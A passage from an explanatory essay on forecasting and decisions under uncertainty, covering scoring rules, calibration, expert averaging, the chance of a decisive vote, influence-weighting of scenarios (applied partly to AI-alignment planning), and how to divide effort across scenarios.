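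Gneiting proves that the conditional value-at-risk, a popular measure in finance, isn't elicitable either. This measure is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. If a bank asked rival analysts for this number alone, no scoring rule could ensure that the honest answer was always the only one with the best expected score. According to Brehmer (2017), in *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management*, the mathematicians Fissler and Ziegel showed that a suitable rule exists for scoring two numbers together, if the analysts also report the quantile at which the worst cases begin. Similarly, the variance can be scored this way if the analysts also report the mean.

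### One forecast for many users

Users of the same forecast may face different losses. Suppose a weather service puts the chance of frost tonight at 20%. One farmer would lose 1,000 if frost hit her unprotected crop, and protecting it would cost 100. Her expected loss without protection is 0.2 × 1,000 = 200, so she should pay the 100. Her neighbour would also lose 1,000, but protecting his crop would cost 300, which is more than his expected loss of 200, so he should leave it unprotected.

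In general, it is worth protecting when the probability exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss it would avoid. This is the cost-loss rule. The first farmer's ratio is 0.1 and her neighbour's is 0.3, and a 20% risk falls between them. (The flood town's 4% threshold, 2 divided by 50, follows the same rule.)

If the service published only its best guess, "no frost", the first farmer would leave her crop unprotected. If it issued a frost warning instead, her neighbour might waste 300. No single yes-or-no forecast suits both of them, and the service probably doesn't know their costs. Publishing the probability lets each farmer apply their own ratio.

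The same reasoning works for quantities. *Online Quantile Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (Kim, Mahoney and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital deciding whether to add capacity before a possible surge of COVID-19. If adding capacity costs C and a surge without it would cause a loss of L, the hospital should expand when the 1 − C/L quantile of patient numbers exceeds its present capacity. Suppose two hospitals each have 100 beds and a 20% chance of more than 100 patients. A hospital with a C/L of 0.1 should expand, because the 90% quantile is above 100. A hospital with a C/L of 0.3 shouldn't, because the 70% quantile is no higher than 100.

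All this assumes that the published probabilities are right. Real forecasts have errors, and an error harmless to one user may harm another. In *U-Calibration* (2023), Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues give an example in which forecasts with a better accuracy score leave a user worse off. An event happens on half of all days. A forecaster says either 0% or 100% each day and is right 80% of the time. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happens (1 if the event occurs and 0 if not), is 0.2 for these forecasts. Saying 50% every day would score 0.25, which is worse.

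Now take a user who should act whenever the probability is above 10%. When the event happens, she gains 0.9 if she acted and loses 0.9 if she didn't. When it doesn't happen, she loses 0.1 if she acted and gains 0.1 if she didn't. With a forecast of 50% every day, she always acts and gains 40 over a hundred days. If she instead follows the forecaster with the better Brier score, she gains only 30, because she does nothing on the days marked 0%, and the event happens on a fifth of those days.

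The problem is that the forecaster was overconfident. If the forecaster had said 20% and 80% instead of 0% and 100%, the user would have acted every day and gained 40, and the Brier score would have improved to 0.16. Those forecasts would be calibrated, meaning that the event happens 20% of the time when the forecast is 20% and 80% of the time when it is 80%. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that doing well on any one bounded score of this kind can't protect every user, but good calibration can. With well-calibrated forecasts, no user does noticeably worse in the long run than she would by relying on the event's overall frequency.

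That is a fairly low bar, since a forecaster who just repeats the overall frequency meets it. It also doesn't require perfect calibration. A weaker condition, U-calibration, gives every user the same protection, and a forecaster can approach it faster.

Researchers later took on a more ambitious goal, the omnipredictor. This is a single predictor that, for each of many loss functions, does well compared with the best of a set of rival forecasts. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) describes the aim as separating forecasting from the choice of how to act, because the model's builder may not know the users' losses. In *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025) show that omniprediction is strictly easier to achieve than multicalibration, a demanding form of calibration that many earlier methods relied on.

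Kim and colleagues extended the idea from yes-or-no events to sets of quantiles. They combined 18 research groups' forecasts of weekly COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States, made up to four weeks ahead at 23 quantile levels. Over 127 weeks, their omniprediction method generally did better than two combined forecasts that researchers had produced during the pandemic, especially at the longer horizons. A simpler method of weighting the groups came close to it on the measure designed to protect every user. The main comparisons overstate how well both new methods did, because they use whichever setting turned out best in hindsight. But with a setting fixed by theory, the omniprediction method still did at least as well as the pandemic-era forecasts on the national data.

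### Averaging experts' single numbers

People with point forecasts from several experts often average them. The review *Forecasting* (2020) calls the simple average surprisingly robust and reports that it often does better than more complicated weightings. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, argues that analysts should not combine experts' point forecasts at all, but should ask for distributions and combine those.

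His reason is that the errors have very fat tails: enormous errors are common enough to dominate the average. Cooke illustrates this in an earlier conference paper, *Wisdom or Madness* (2025). The running average of random numbers between 0 and 1 soon settles near 0.5. If we instead average 1 divided by each number, so that 0.1 becomes 10, the average never settles, because occasionally a number very close to zero produces a value large enough to move it. If experts' errors behave like this, consulting more experts adds more enormous errors instead of cancelling them out.

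The conference paper uses 10,189 forecasts by 698 experts on 40 panels. The experts gave their 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for quantities whose true values were known or became known later. Averaging a panel's medians was only slightly better than picking one of its experts at random, and the average error didn't fall as panels got larger. Cooke also cites an earlier comparison of 49 panels, in which averaging the medians gave a mean error of 1,472 times the true value. Combining the experts' distributions with equal weights and taking the median of the result reduced this to 3.8 times. Giving more weight to experts who had done well on test questions reduced it to 2.2 times.

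These figures probably exaggerate the advantage of distributions. They use absolute percentage error, which becomes huge when the true value is close to zero, and one of the averaged forecasts was off by a factor of about a hundred million. However, the running average kept growing even when Cooke left out true values below 0.1. The comparison also replaces both point forecasts with distributions and an average with a median. If five experts say 8, 9, 10, 12 and 10,000, their average is about 2,008, but their median is 10. Taking the median of the point forecasts might have brought much of the same improvement.

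Other data suggest milder tails. *Fat Tails in Human Judgment* examines 73 data sets with over 169,000 estimates and forecasts. It finds clear evidence that large errors are more common than a normal curve implies, but under the curves fitted to most of the data, the average still converges as more estimates are added. It recommends using the midpoint between the average and the median. *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, finds that averaging improves forecasts of growth and inflation, although averaging five to 10 forecasters gives most of the gain.

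The kind of question may explain much of the difference. Averaging seems reasonable for quantities like next year's inflation, because economists are unlikely to be wrong by a factor of a thousand. It seems risky for quantities like the volume of an eruption, where volcanologists might be wrong by that much.

Even where averaging works well, the forecasters need to report the same summary. The average of the three colleagues' guesses about the permit is about 10 weeks, close to their median, but a client for whom each week of underestimation costs nine times as much as a week of overestimation needs an estimate of 36 weeks. He couldn't work that out from guesses of 3.7, 10 and 16.5 weeks. If the colleagues gave him their distributions instead, he would see that all three were the same and could read off the 90% quantile.

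## Weighting scenarios by the difference an action makes

Once a person has a distribution, they still have to decide how much each scenario should count in the choice. The rule follows from the definition of expected value. Let p(s) be the probability of scenario s, and V(a, s) the payoff of action a in that scenario. The advantage of action a over action b is

Σ p(s)V(a, s) − Σ p(s)V(b, s) = Σ p(s)[V(a, s) − V(b, s)]

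where Σ means adding up over all the scenarios. The part in square brackets is the influence of a in scenario s. Multiplying it by p(s) gives the scenario's influence weight. A scenario where both actions do equally well, such as a flood high enough to pour over the town's barrier, adds nothing to the sum, however likely it is.

The formula uses the same p(s) for both actions, so the scenarios have to be things the choice can't change. For the cyclist with the lock, "a thief walks past" is a suitable scenario and "the bicycle gets stolen" isn't. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a thief walks past, and a thief always takes an unlocked bicycle worth 300 and never a locked one. The lock then has an influence of 300 if a thief comes and none otherwise, so it is worth 30, minus the wasted minute.

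If an action never does harm, it is convenient to express its influence weights as percentages of their total. Percentages would mean little for the flood barrier, whose weights were −1.2, −0.6 and +4.8, and only the sum of those weights matters.

### One vote among a million

Voting is an extreme case because a single vote affects the result in almost no scenario. Suppose a resident is deciding whether to vote for the mayor in a two-candidate election. A million other people will vote, a coin toss will settle any tie, and her best guess is that 51% of the others support the mayor. If the mayor would win or lose by 20,000 votes without her, her vote changes nothing. It matters only if the others split 500,000 to 500,000.

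One way to estimate the chance of a tie is to treat the other voters as a million tosses of a weighted coin, each with a 51% chance of landing for the mayor. This is the binomial model. For n voters and a fixed level of support m, the chance of a tie is approximately

√(2/πn) × [4m(1 − m)]^(n/2)

The chance here is 0.0008 × 0.9996^500,000, or about 1 in 10^90. That is so small that the resident might as well stay at home, even if the whole city's future were at stake.

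The arithmetic is correct, but it treats the 51% as exact. The result of a million coin tosses is usually within 0.05 percentage points of the average, so under the model the challenger's chance of winning is about 3 in 10^89, which is implausibly low for a race at 51 to 49. In *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, Barnett (2020) likewise says the binomial model vastly underestimates the probability of an upset.

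Now suppose the resident admits that support could easily be a couple of points higher or lower than 51%, and her beliefs follow a normal curve with a mean of 51% and a standard deviation of 2 points. The mayor's share then has about a 17.5% chance of being between 49.5% and 50.5%. With a million voters, that range contains 10,000 possible vote totals, all about equally likely, so the chance of exactly 500,000 votes is about 17.5% divided by 10,000, or 1 in 57,000.

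In general, the chance of a tie among n voters is approximately f(0.5)/n, where f(0.5) is the height of the density curve at 50% support. The approximation works as long as the uncertainty about support is much wider than the scatter of the coin tosses. Gelman, King and Boscardin (1998) use it for American presidential elections in *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred*. The table gives the chance of a tie among a million voters under different assumptions.

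| Uncertainty about support (standard deviation) | Expected support of 50% | Expected support of 51% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 10^90 |
| 0.5 points | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 1 point | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 41,000 |
| 2 points | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 57,000 |
| 10 points | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 250,000 |

Moving the best guess by one point changes the answer by a factor of about 10^87 if there is no uncertainty, but hardly changes it if there are 2 points of uncertainty. But more uncertainty doesn't always make a tie more likely. If the mayor has a small lead, some doubt about the lead makes a tie more likely, but a lot of doubt makes it less likely again because the probability is also spread over landslides.

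The exact shape of the curve doesn't matter much either. Pruss (2024), in *Does one's vote make a difference?*, assumes that support is equally likely to be anywhere between 48% and 52%. The density is then 1/0.04 = 25, so the chance of a tie among a million voters is 1 in 40,000.

A chance of 1 in 57,000 can be worth acting on if the stakes are large enough. Suppose each of a million people would be $10 better off under the mayor than under the challenger, a total of $10 million. Without the resident's vote, the mayor would still win half of the ties on the coin toss, so the vote has an influence of $5 million in a tie and nothing otherwise. Its expected influence is $5 million divided by 57,000, or about $88. This assumes that the resident cares about everyone's $10 as much as her own. If she counts only her own, the expected influence is less than a hundredth of a cent.

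The size of the electorate makes little difference to this calculation, because with ten times as many people, a tie is about a tenth as likely but the total benefit is ten times as large. Barnett concludes that voting is worthwhile for a public-spirited person if the chance of making or breaking a tie is at least 1 divided by the number of citizens and the average benefit per citizen is more than twice the cost of voting.

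### From 1 in 10^2,659 to 1 in 10 million

Philosophers and political scientists have published estimates for real elections that differ as widely as those in the top row of the table. The low estimates rely heavily on a formula in *Democracy and Decision*, a 1993 book by Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky. In *On the Probability of Being Decisive*, Jason Brennan (2012) explains that the formula's two inputs are the expected number of voters and the leading candidate's expected share of the vote. The probability falls slowly as the number of voters rises, and very fast as the expected share moves away from 50%.

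Jason Brennan had applied the formula in his book *The Ethics of Voting* to an imaginary candidate whose victory would be worth $33 billion to the public. With 122 million voters, each with a 50.5% chance of supporting her, the chance of a tie is around 1 in 10^2,659. The expected benefit of a vote is then $4.77 × 10^−2650. But Barnett points out that if each voter's chance of supporting her were exactly 50%, a vote would be worth more than a million dollars under the same model. The half-point difference is well within the error of any poll.

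The best-known high estimates come from Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, who used a forecast of the 2008 presidential election. Each American state has a number of electoral votes, which nearly always all go to the candidate who wins that state, and a candidate needs a majority of them to become president. A single vote is therefore decisive only if its state is tied and the country's result depends on that state. The researchers simulated the election 10,000 times from polls available on 24 October, letting errors in different states go in the same direction, as they usually do. For each state they then

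1. counted how often its electoral votes were needed for a win;
2. looked only at those simulations and worked out the density of the state's vote margin at zero;
3. multiplied the two probabilities.

The chance that one vote would decide the election was about 1 in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, and 1 in 60 million for a randomly chosen voter. It is the chance that a state's electoral votes are needed, multiplied by the chance of a tie in that state if they are. One can be high where the other is low. California's electoral votes had an 18% chance of being needed, but the chance of a tie in that case was only 1 in 100 million. New Hampshire's had a less than 1% chance of being needed, but the chance of a tie in that case was 1 in 70,000.

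Brennan's reply to Gelman is partly an appeal to numbers. Most published papers use some version of the binomial model, he writes, and Gelman had not explained where Brennan and Lomasky went wrong. But the 1998 paper by Gelman and colleagues had already explained what is wrong with binomial models in general: the probabilities they produce don't match, even approximately, how uncertain people are before an election. A good estimate has to include the error in the forecast, and the binomial model leaves it out. (Brennan also says that he has no stake in the dispute. A high estimate would make it harder for him to deny that people have a duty to vote, but easier to argue that those who do vote must vote well.)

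Election records favour Gelman. If the binomial model with a fixed lead were right, one-vote margins would almost never occur in large electorates. *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote* (Mulligan and Hunter, 2003) found that in American legislative elections the frequency of one-vote margins falls roughly in inverse proportion to the size of the election, over a wide range of sizes, as f(0.5)/n predicts. *Casting the Decisive Vote* (Ord, 2023) describes the 1985 election in Victoria, Australia, in which nearly 2.5 million people voted and control of the state's upper house came down to a single vote in one district. One case picked out afterwards can't establish how common such results are, but it is strong evidence against a model on which they should never happen in the lifetime of the universe.

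Brennan also worries that officials and courts decide very close elections, so no single vote ever does. The possibility of a recount means there is no sharp cutoff at 50%. Instead, an extra vote anywhere in the disputed range slightly raises the chance that the voter's side will win, avoid or obtain a recount. Ord notes that these small effects add up to about the same total as they would with a sharp cutoff.

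Estimates of the chance of a decisive vote are much less reliable for one-sided states than for close ones. Gelman, Silver and Edlin assumed a distribution with fatter tails than the normal, to allow for unanticipated shocks. This lowered the chance in Ohio only from 3.4 to 3.1 in 100 million, but raised it in the overwhelmingly Democratic District of Columbia from about 5 in 10^85 to 2 in 10^12. A forecaster could not determine from any set of past elections which of the District's two estimates is closer to the truth, and a voter there has good reason to treat both as zero.

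### A lower limit that needs no forecast

Ord's method avoids most of the modelling. It needs only the number of other voters, n, and the underdog's chance of winning, p_u. It assumes that the distribution of the mayor's vote share has a single peak, so that results become less likely the further they are from the most likely one.

The peak may be above or below 50%, but it can't be on both sides. On the side without the peak, the probabilities never fall as the results get closer to 50%. That side contains about n/2 possible vote totals and has a total probability of at least p_u, because each side corresponds to a win for one of the candidates. An exact tie is at least as likely as any other result on that side, so it must be at least as likely as the average one. This gives

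chance of a decisive vote ≥ p_u ÷ (n/2) = 2p_u/n

Anyone who thinks the underdog has a 10% chance of winning is committed to a lower limit of 1 in 5n, whatever else they believe about the election.

Barnett independently found a similar result. He adds the assumption that if the favourite fails to win a majority, there is at least an even chance that she comes within ten points of her opponent. American Senate races from 2010 to 2018 support this, since the gap was under ten points in 11 of the 12 upsets he lists. The extra assumption raises the lower limit to 10p_u/n. In the mayor's election, where the challenger has a 31% chance, Ord's limit is about 1 in 1.6 million and Barnett's is about 1 in 320,000. Both lower limits are well below the estimate of 1 in 57,000.

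The minimum chance in Ord's result depends on the underdog's chance of winning, though readers sometimes take it to be 1 in n for every voter. Gelman (2024) recommended Ord's argument in a blog post, *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*. When a reader objected that mathematics could not guarantee every voter a 1 in n chance, Gelman agreed that the chance of a tie in California is far below 1 in 20 million, roughly the number of people who vote there. This is consistent with Ord's formula, because if the underdog's chance in California is one in a million, the minimum is only 1 in 500,000n.

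Two-level elections make the problem worse for voters in safe places. Ord cautions that if California were tied, the rest of the country would probably have swung so far to the Republicans that California's electoral votes wouldn't change the result.

### Should plans assume success?

People who work on risks from AI face a version of the voter's problem. In *When you plan according to your AI timelines, should you put more...*, posted to the online forums LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023, Jeffrey Ladish (2023) considered artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant a system with much more power to shape events than human civilisation has. He assumed that humanity would die out unless the system was aligned, meaning roughly that it had the goals its makers intended. He asked whether someone working on alignment should plan around the date by which AGI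 is as likely as not to arrive, or around the equivalent date in only those futures where alignment succeeds.

Ladish leaned towards the second. He put a 70% chance on AGI within 20 years, but for strategy he planned around roughly 30 years, a figure he had estimated only in passing. He used the longer figure because he thought that in over 80% of the futures that go well, people would gain more than five extra years, either by agreeing to hold off or by using a limited AI system to help them.

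The 30 years depend partly on the work Ladish is planning. Most shipwreck survivors may have spent hours in a lifeboat, but that doesn't mean a passenger on a sinking ship has hours to find one. Ladish saw this, and insisted that the later date didn't remove the urgency, because people would mostly have to work to gain that time. But a plan needs scenarios that don't assume its success, such as one in which nobody does anything more to delay AGI.

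Several replies were closer to the rule of weighting by influence. Yonatan Cale objected to using any median, because more than one outcome can be worth preparing for. He credited an essay by Scott Alexander for this way of thinking. Jackson Wagner compared the problem to a close election. He would concentrate on futures balanced between survival and disaster, because effort is wasted in doomed futures and hardly needed in those that go very well.

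In the LessWrong version of the discussion, a commenter turned this thought into a formula. Each possible year for AGI should get a weight equal to its probability multiplied by P(doom) − P(doom)², where P(doom) is the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives in that year. Writing q for the chance of success, which is 1 − P(doom), this is the same as

weight of scenario s = p(s) × q(1 − q)

The comment gives no derivation, but one follows from a simple assumption about how effort works.

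### Where q(1 − q) comes from

If the chance of success is q, the odds are q/(1 − q), so a 50% chance has odds of 1 and a 95% chance has odds of 19. Suppose that a research project would multiply the odds by 1.1 in every scenario, which adds a fixed amount to the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). If success is already 95% likely, the odds rise from 19 to 20.9 and the chance rises to 95.4%. If success is 50% likely, the chance rises to 52.4%. The project does over five times as much good in the second case, because a given change in the log-odds, in either direction, changes the probability more when success and failure are about equally likely.

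For small efforts, calculus gives the general rule. If L is the log-odds, then q = 1/(1 + e^(−L)), and the rate at which q rises with L is

dq/dL = q(1 − q)

A small shift of δ in the log-odds therefore raises the chance of success by about δ × q(1 − q). If success is worth W more than failure, the project's influence in a scenario is δ × q(1 − q) × W. When δ and W are the same in every scenario, the percentages depend only on p(s) × q(1 − q).

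This is the voter's calculation in another form. Suppose success requires the combined effect of everything that helps to exceed some threshold, as the mayor's victory requires her share to exceed 50%. If uncertainty about that combined effect follows a logistic distribution, which is similar to a normal distribution, then in suitable units q(1 − q) is exactly the height of its density curve at the threshold, which corresponds to f(0.5) in the election.

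Suppose a group thinks that alignment will turn out to be easy, middling or hard, with the probabilities in the table. (These numbers, like the mayor's, are only for illustration. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.)

| | Easy | Middling | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the scenario, p | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Chance of success in it, q | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Rise in q if the odds are multiplied by 1.1 | 0.43 points | 2.38 points | 0.47 points |
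| Share of influence weight, from p × q(1 − q) | 26% | 69% | 4% |
| Share after assuming success, from p × q | 79% | 21% | 1% |
| Share after assuming failure, from p × (1 − q) | 11% | 55% | 35% |

The easy scenario is twice as likely as the middling one but gets well under half as much influence weight. Assuming success gives the easy scenario 79%, mostly because success is so likely there with or without the group. The commenter who proposed the formula thought this was clearly backwards, and asked why anyone who assumes success shouldn't just as well assume failure, since the futures that fail are the ones where help is needed.

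The percentages depend on the assumption that effort shifts the log-odds equally in every scenario. If the group's work would be three times as effective in the easy scenario, perhaps because existing methods would apply directly, that scenario's share would rise from 26% to 52%. Differences in the stakes can matter as much. If success in the hard scenario were worth ten times as much as in the others, that scenario's share would rise from 4% to 31%. The full weight is p × δ × q(1 − q) × W, and anyone with reason to think that δ or W varies should use their own estimates. The short formula is a reasonable starting point for people who don't know how δ and W vary, which probably includes most people working on the problem.

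### Playing to your outs

There is a reasonable argument for assuming success, which card players call playing to your outs. An out is a card that would rescue a losing hand. Suppose a player will lose unless her next card is an ace. If only winning the game matters, she should play this turn as though the ace is coming, however unlikely it is, because she will lose without it whatever she does.

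The rule of influence weights supports her conclusion. Her choice makes no difference in any scenario without an ace, so the scenario with one gets all the weight. But if she is playing for money and can still fold, her choice affects how much she loses when the ace doesn't come, so she can no longer ignore those scenarios.

The argument applies less well to the group in the table, because its successful futures include many in which alignment would have succeeded anyway, like hands that win however badly the player plays them. In the easy scenario, the project raises the chance of success from 95% to 95.4%. If the group assumes success, it counts every success in that scenario, though only about one in 220 is due to the project.

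This problem nearly disappears if success is unlikely in every scenario. Dividing all three chances of success in the table by ten, to 9.5%, 5% and 0.5%, gives influence weights of 78%, 21% and 1%, almost identical to the weights from assuming success. When q is small, 1 − q is close to 1, so q(1 − q) is close to q. The card player's advice therefore leads to little error for someone who thinks humanity is very likely to fail. A fairly optimistic person shouldn't follow it, although optimists may find it more natural to assume success.

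Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, warned against a version of this reasoning in his 2022 essay on "death with dignity". He imagines someone who wants to act as if a clever scheme will save the world, despite strong arguments that it can't, because if those arguments are right, everyone will die anyway. Yudkowsky answers that a person who conditions on something false is no longer planning for the real world. He prefers to judge an effort by how much it raises humanity's log-odds of survival, the same quantity that produces the weight q(1 − q).

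The warning is partly about psychology and partly about arithmetic. Suppose a group plans on alignment being easy, governments cooperating and AGI arriving late, and each of these has an independent 20% chance. All three happen together in only 1 future in 125, and the plan is designed for that future. It might still be the best plan if the group could do nothing useful in the other 124, as the card player can do nothing without her ace. But people rarely check whether that condition holds, and it usually doesn't, since someone who admits that governments may not cooperate can often find work that would help even then.

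Another comment in the same discussion warns that people may adjust such calculations to make themselves more comfortable. It also points out that people with different skills may try to save different possible worlds, with plans that interfere with one another. This could happen even if each person's assumptions are defensible on their own.

### Misusing the weights

Influence weights are positive and add up to 100%, as probabilities do, but they don't measure how likely each scenario is. In the table, the overall chance of success is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 72.5%. A group that mistook its influence weights for probabilities would calculate 60% instead. It would also be likely to count influence twice. If it treated 26%, 69% and 4% as the new probabilities and multiplied by q(1 − q) again, the middling scenario's share would rise to 92%, and the group might wrongly ignore the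 other scenarios.

A different decision also needs different weights, even when the beliefs are the same. Ladish used his ordinary expectations about AGI for the list of things he wanted to do before he died, and Wagner agreed that having children or saving for retirement calls for separate reasoning. Saving for retirement has no effect on whether alignment succeeds, so q(1 − q) is irrelevant to that decision. The weights should depend instead on how much the savings would be worth in each future.

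An important scenario may offer little chance to influence the outcome. For the 2016 presidential election, an analyst who publishes as pakremp repeated the calculation of Gelman, Silver and Edlin and found that California's electoral votes had a 61% chance of being critical to the result, by far the highest of any state. New Hampshire's had a 4% chance. But a Californian voter's chance of deciding the election was about 1 in 7 billion, compared with 1 in 1 million in New Hampshire, because everyone knew which way California would go. Similarly, disaster is most likely in the table's hard scenario, but that scenario gets only 4% of the weight. A group that cares most about it would need to find something that works especially well there, since caring about the scenario doesn't make ordinary work more effective.

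Which futures are marginal depends on the strategy and on what other people are expected to do. Wagner's advice to focus on "the marginal future" seems to offer a single scenario to people who would like to use one instead of weights. A commenter who replied to him in the discussion accepted his reasoning but denied that there is a single marginal future.

Each of the last three rows of the table gives the right weights for a different kind of action. For a project that multiplies the odds of success, they are 26%, 69% and 4%. A plan for sharing the wealth from AGI fairly would be worth the same wherever alignment succeeds and nothing where it fails. Its influence in each scenario is therefore proportional to q, so the right weights are those from assuming success, which are 79%, 21% and 1%. For a shelter that would save some people after a failure and be useless otherwise, the weights are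 11%, 55% and 35%.

Which scenarios matter also depends on the size of the action. For a single voter in the mayor's election, the only scenario that matters is an exact tie. A campaign for the challenger that could bring out 30,000 extra supporters would change the result in every scenario where he would otherwise lose by fewer than 30,000 votes. Those scenarios include the best guess, in which he loses by 20,000, and the campaign would raise his chance of winning from 31% to 60%. The campaign therefore has good reason to plan for the most likely scenario, which the voter can ignore, even though both have the same beliefs about the election.

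## Dividing effort across scenarios

A voter has only one vote, but a foundation or a research field can divide its effort among several scenarios. The best division depends on both the influence weights and how fast returns diminish, meaning how quickly the benefit of each extra unit of effort falls as a scenario receives more.

### Three plans from the same weights

Suppose a foundation has 100 days of staff time to prepare for three scenarios, and work for one scenario is useless in the others. For equal amounts of work, the scenarios have influence weights of 50%, 30% and 20%. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are their shares of the time, the expected good done is

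0.5 f(x₁) + 0.3 f(x₂) + 0.2 f(x₃)

where f is a curve showing how the good done in a scenario grows with effort. If a day would do more good in another scenario, the foundation should move it there. It has the best plan when no such move is left.

With constant returns, f(x) = x, and a day spent on the first scenario always does more good than a day spent on either of the others, so the foundation should spend all 100 days on the first.

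With logarithmic returns, f(x) = log x, and each doubling of effort adds the same amount of good. The value of an extra day is then proportional to the scenario's weight divided by its share of the time. These values are equal when

0.5/x₁ = 0.3/x₂ = 0.2/x₃

so the best shares are the weights themselves, 50%, 30% and 20%.

With square-root returns, f(x) = √x, doing twice as much good takes four times the effort. The value of an extra day is proportional to the weight divided by √x, so the best shares are proportional to the squares of the weights, which are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing each square by their total of 0.38 gives shares of about 66%, 24% and 11%.

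All three cases belong to one family, in which the value of extra effort is proportional to 1/x^η and a larger η means that returns diminish faster. The best shares are proportional to each weight raised to the power 1/η. (Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.)

| Returns | η | First scenario | Second scenario | Third scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
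| Slowly diminishing | 0.375 | 74% | 19% | 6% |
| Square root | 0.5 | 66% | 24% | 11% |
| Logarithmic | 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Faster than logarithmic | 2 | 42% | 32% | 26% |

A moderate mistake about the curve does little harm. If returns really follow the square root and the foundation divides its time 50/30/20, it still does 98.5% as much good as it could have. Even if it divided its time into three equal shares, it would achieve 94%.

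### How fast returns diminish

The usual argument for logarithmic returns applies to problems of unknown difficulty. Suppose a problem could take anything from one day to a million days to solve, and the time needed is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range. Going from 10 days of work to 100 has a one in six chance of solving it, and so does going from 100 to 1,000. The second step takes ten times as much work, so each day adds on average a tenth as much to the chance of success. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that expected benefits should often follow roughly this pattern, and went on to consider fields containing many such problems.

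Another approach is to derive returns from the opportunities a funder could pay for. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* assumes that the funder takes the best opportunities first and that the supply at each level of cost-effectiveness follows a power law, which leads to returns of the 1/x^η kind. If the supply falls with the square of cost-effectiveness, returns are logarithmic (η = 1). If mediocre opportunities are even more plentiful compared with excellent ones, returns diminish more slowly, because a funder who has used up the best can find many that are nearly as good. The large funder Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, treated returns as logarithmic by default but used an η of 0.375 for the charity evaluator GiveWell. With the weights in the table, lowering η from 1 to 0.375 would raise the first scenario's share from 50% to 74%.

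Neither approach describes very small efforts well. Taken literally, logarithmic returns make the first hour of work on an untouched problem infinitely valuable. Some projects also achieve nothing below a minimum size. A vaccine project, for example, achieves nothing if its developer runs out of money before the trials. If each of the foundation's three projects needed at least 60 days to be of any use, dividing 100 days 50/30/20 would waste all of them.

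### One donor and a whole field

Suppose a field has already spent $70 million on the first scenario, $20 million on the second and $10 million on the third, and returns are logarithmic. The value of an extra dollar is proportional to 0.5/70 in the first, 0.3/20 in the second and 0.2/10 in the third. An extra dollar for the third scenario therefore does 2.8 times as much good as one for the first, even though the third has the lowest weight.

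A donor with $1,000 should give all of it to the third scenario. Her gift lowers the value of the next dollar there by only about 0.01%. She would have to give about $3.3 million before the second scenario became an equally good use of her money.

The economist Steven Landsburg made the general argument in 1997. According to Econlib (2008), he showed that under weak assumptions a rational altruist will give to only one charity, because one person's donations are very unlikely to turn the most important cause into the second most important. The gain from a set of small gifts is approximately the sum of each gift multiplied by the value of an extra dollar at that charity. With constant returns like these, the whole budget should go where an extra dollar is worth most. *The one charity theorem* adds that uncertainty about the charities doesn't change this, since expected value already includes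 it, so an unsure donor should still give everything to the charity she guesses is best.

A large funder can spend enough on one option to change how the options rank. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, says that Open Philanthropy's global health programme tried to fund each area until an extra dollar did equal good in all of them. She imagines a funder choosing between malaria in sub-Saharan Africa and childhood cancer in the United States. It would start with malaria, where a dollar probably saves more lives, and fund cancer only after it had used up enough of the cheapest ways to prevent malaria deaths. She notes that no existing philanthropic organisation is large enough to reach that point. Size alone therefore doesn't justify spreading money if one option starts far enough ahead.

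A person's career is often indivisible as well as small. A graduate student who devotes half her thesis to one scenario, three tenths to another and a fifth to a third will write a rather bad thesis. She should normally choose the single topic with the highest expected value, given her abilities. In the field above, the third scenario has a 2.8-to-1 advantage over the first, but if she would be three times as productive on the first as on the third, she should work on the first.

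### When everyone makes the same bet

Suppose 100 researchers are about to start work in an empty field with three scenarios, weighted 50%, 30% and 20%, and square-root returns. If each picks the best topic without considering the others, all 100 will work on the first scenario. Together they will do only 81% as much good as if they had split 66/24/11 across the three. Each choice looks right on its own because the first researcher in the field should choose the first scenario.

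The researchers would avoid this by choosing one at a time and checking what earlier researchers had chosen. The first would choose the first scenario, which has a weight of 0.5. A second researcher there would add only 0.41 times as much as the first, or 0.21 after weighting. Starting work on the second scenario is worth 0.3, so the second researcher would choose that instead. The third would go back to the first scenario, and the fourth would start work on the third. After all 100 had chosen, they would be divided almost exactly 66/24/11.

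If they have to choose at the same moment, each could pick a topic at random, with chances of 66%, 24% and 11% (scaled to add up to 100%). They shouldn't all respond to the same report of a neglected topic, since that might leave no one working on another. *EA Forum's Philanthropic diversification* describes the same problem among donors, who may jointly give so much to a favourite charity that it is no longer the best use of the money, and treats this as a reason to coordinate.

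The correction should include the effort other people will probably make later, as well as what they have already done. A researcher who moves to a topic because nobody is working on it will have underestimated other people's effort if a government assigns 500 people to it a month later.

### Spreading effort and hedging

Hedging means accepting a lower expected value in return for less risk. People often use the word for any plan that covers several scenarios, but such a plan can also have the highest expected value.

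Suppose a charity is preparing for one of two diseases. There is a 60% chance that disease A will arrive and a 40% chance that disease B will. If the charity spends its whole budget on the right disease, it will help 100 people. With constant returns, spending everything on A helps 60 people on average, with a 40% risk of helping nobody. Dividing the budget equally is a hedge that helps 50 people for certain, which is 10 fewer than the average from spending everything on A.

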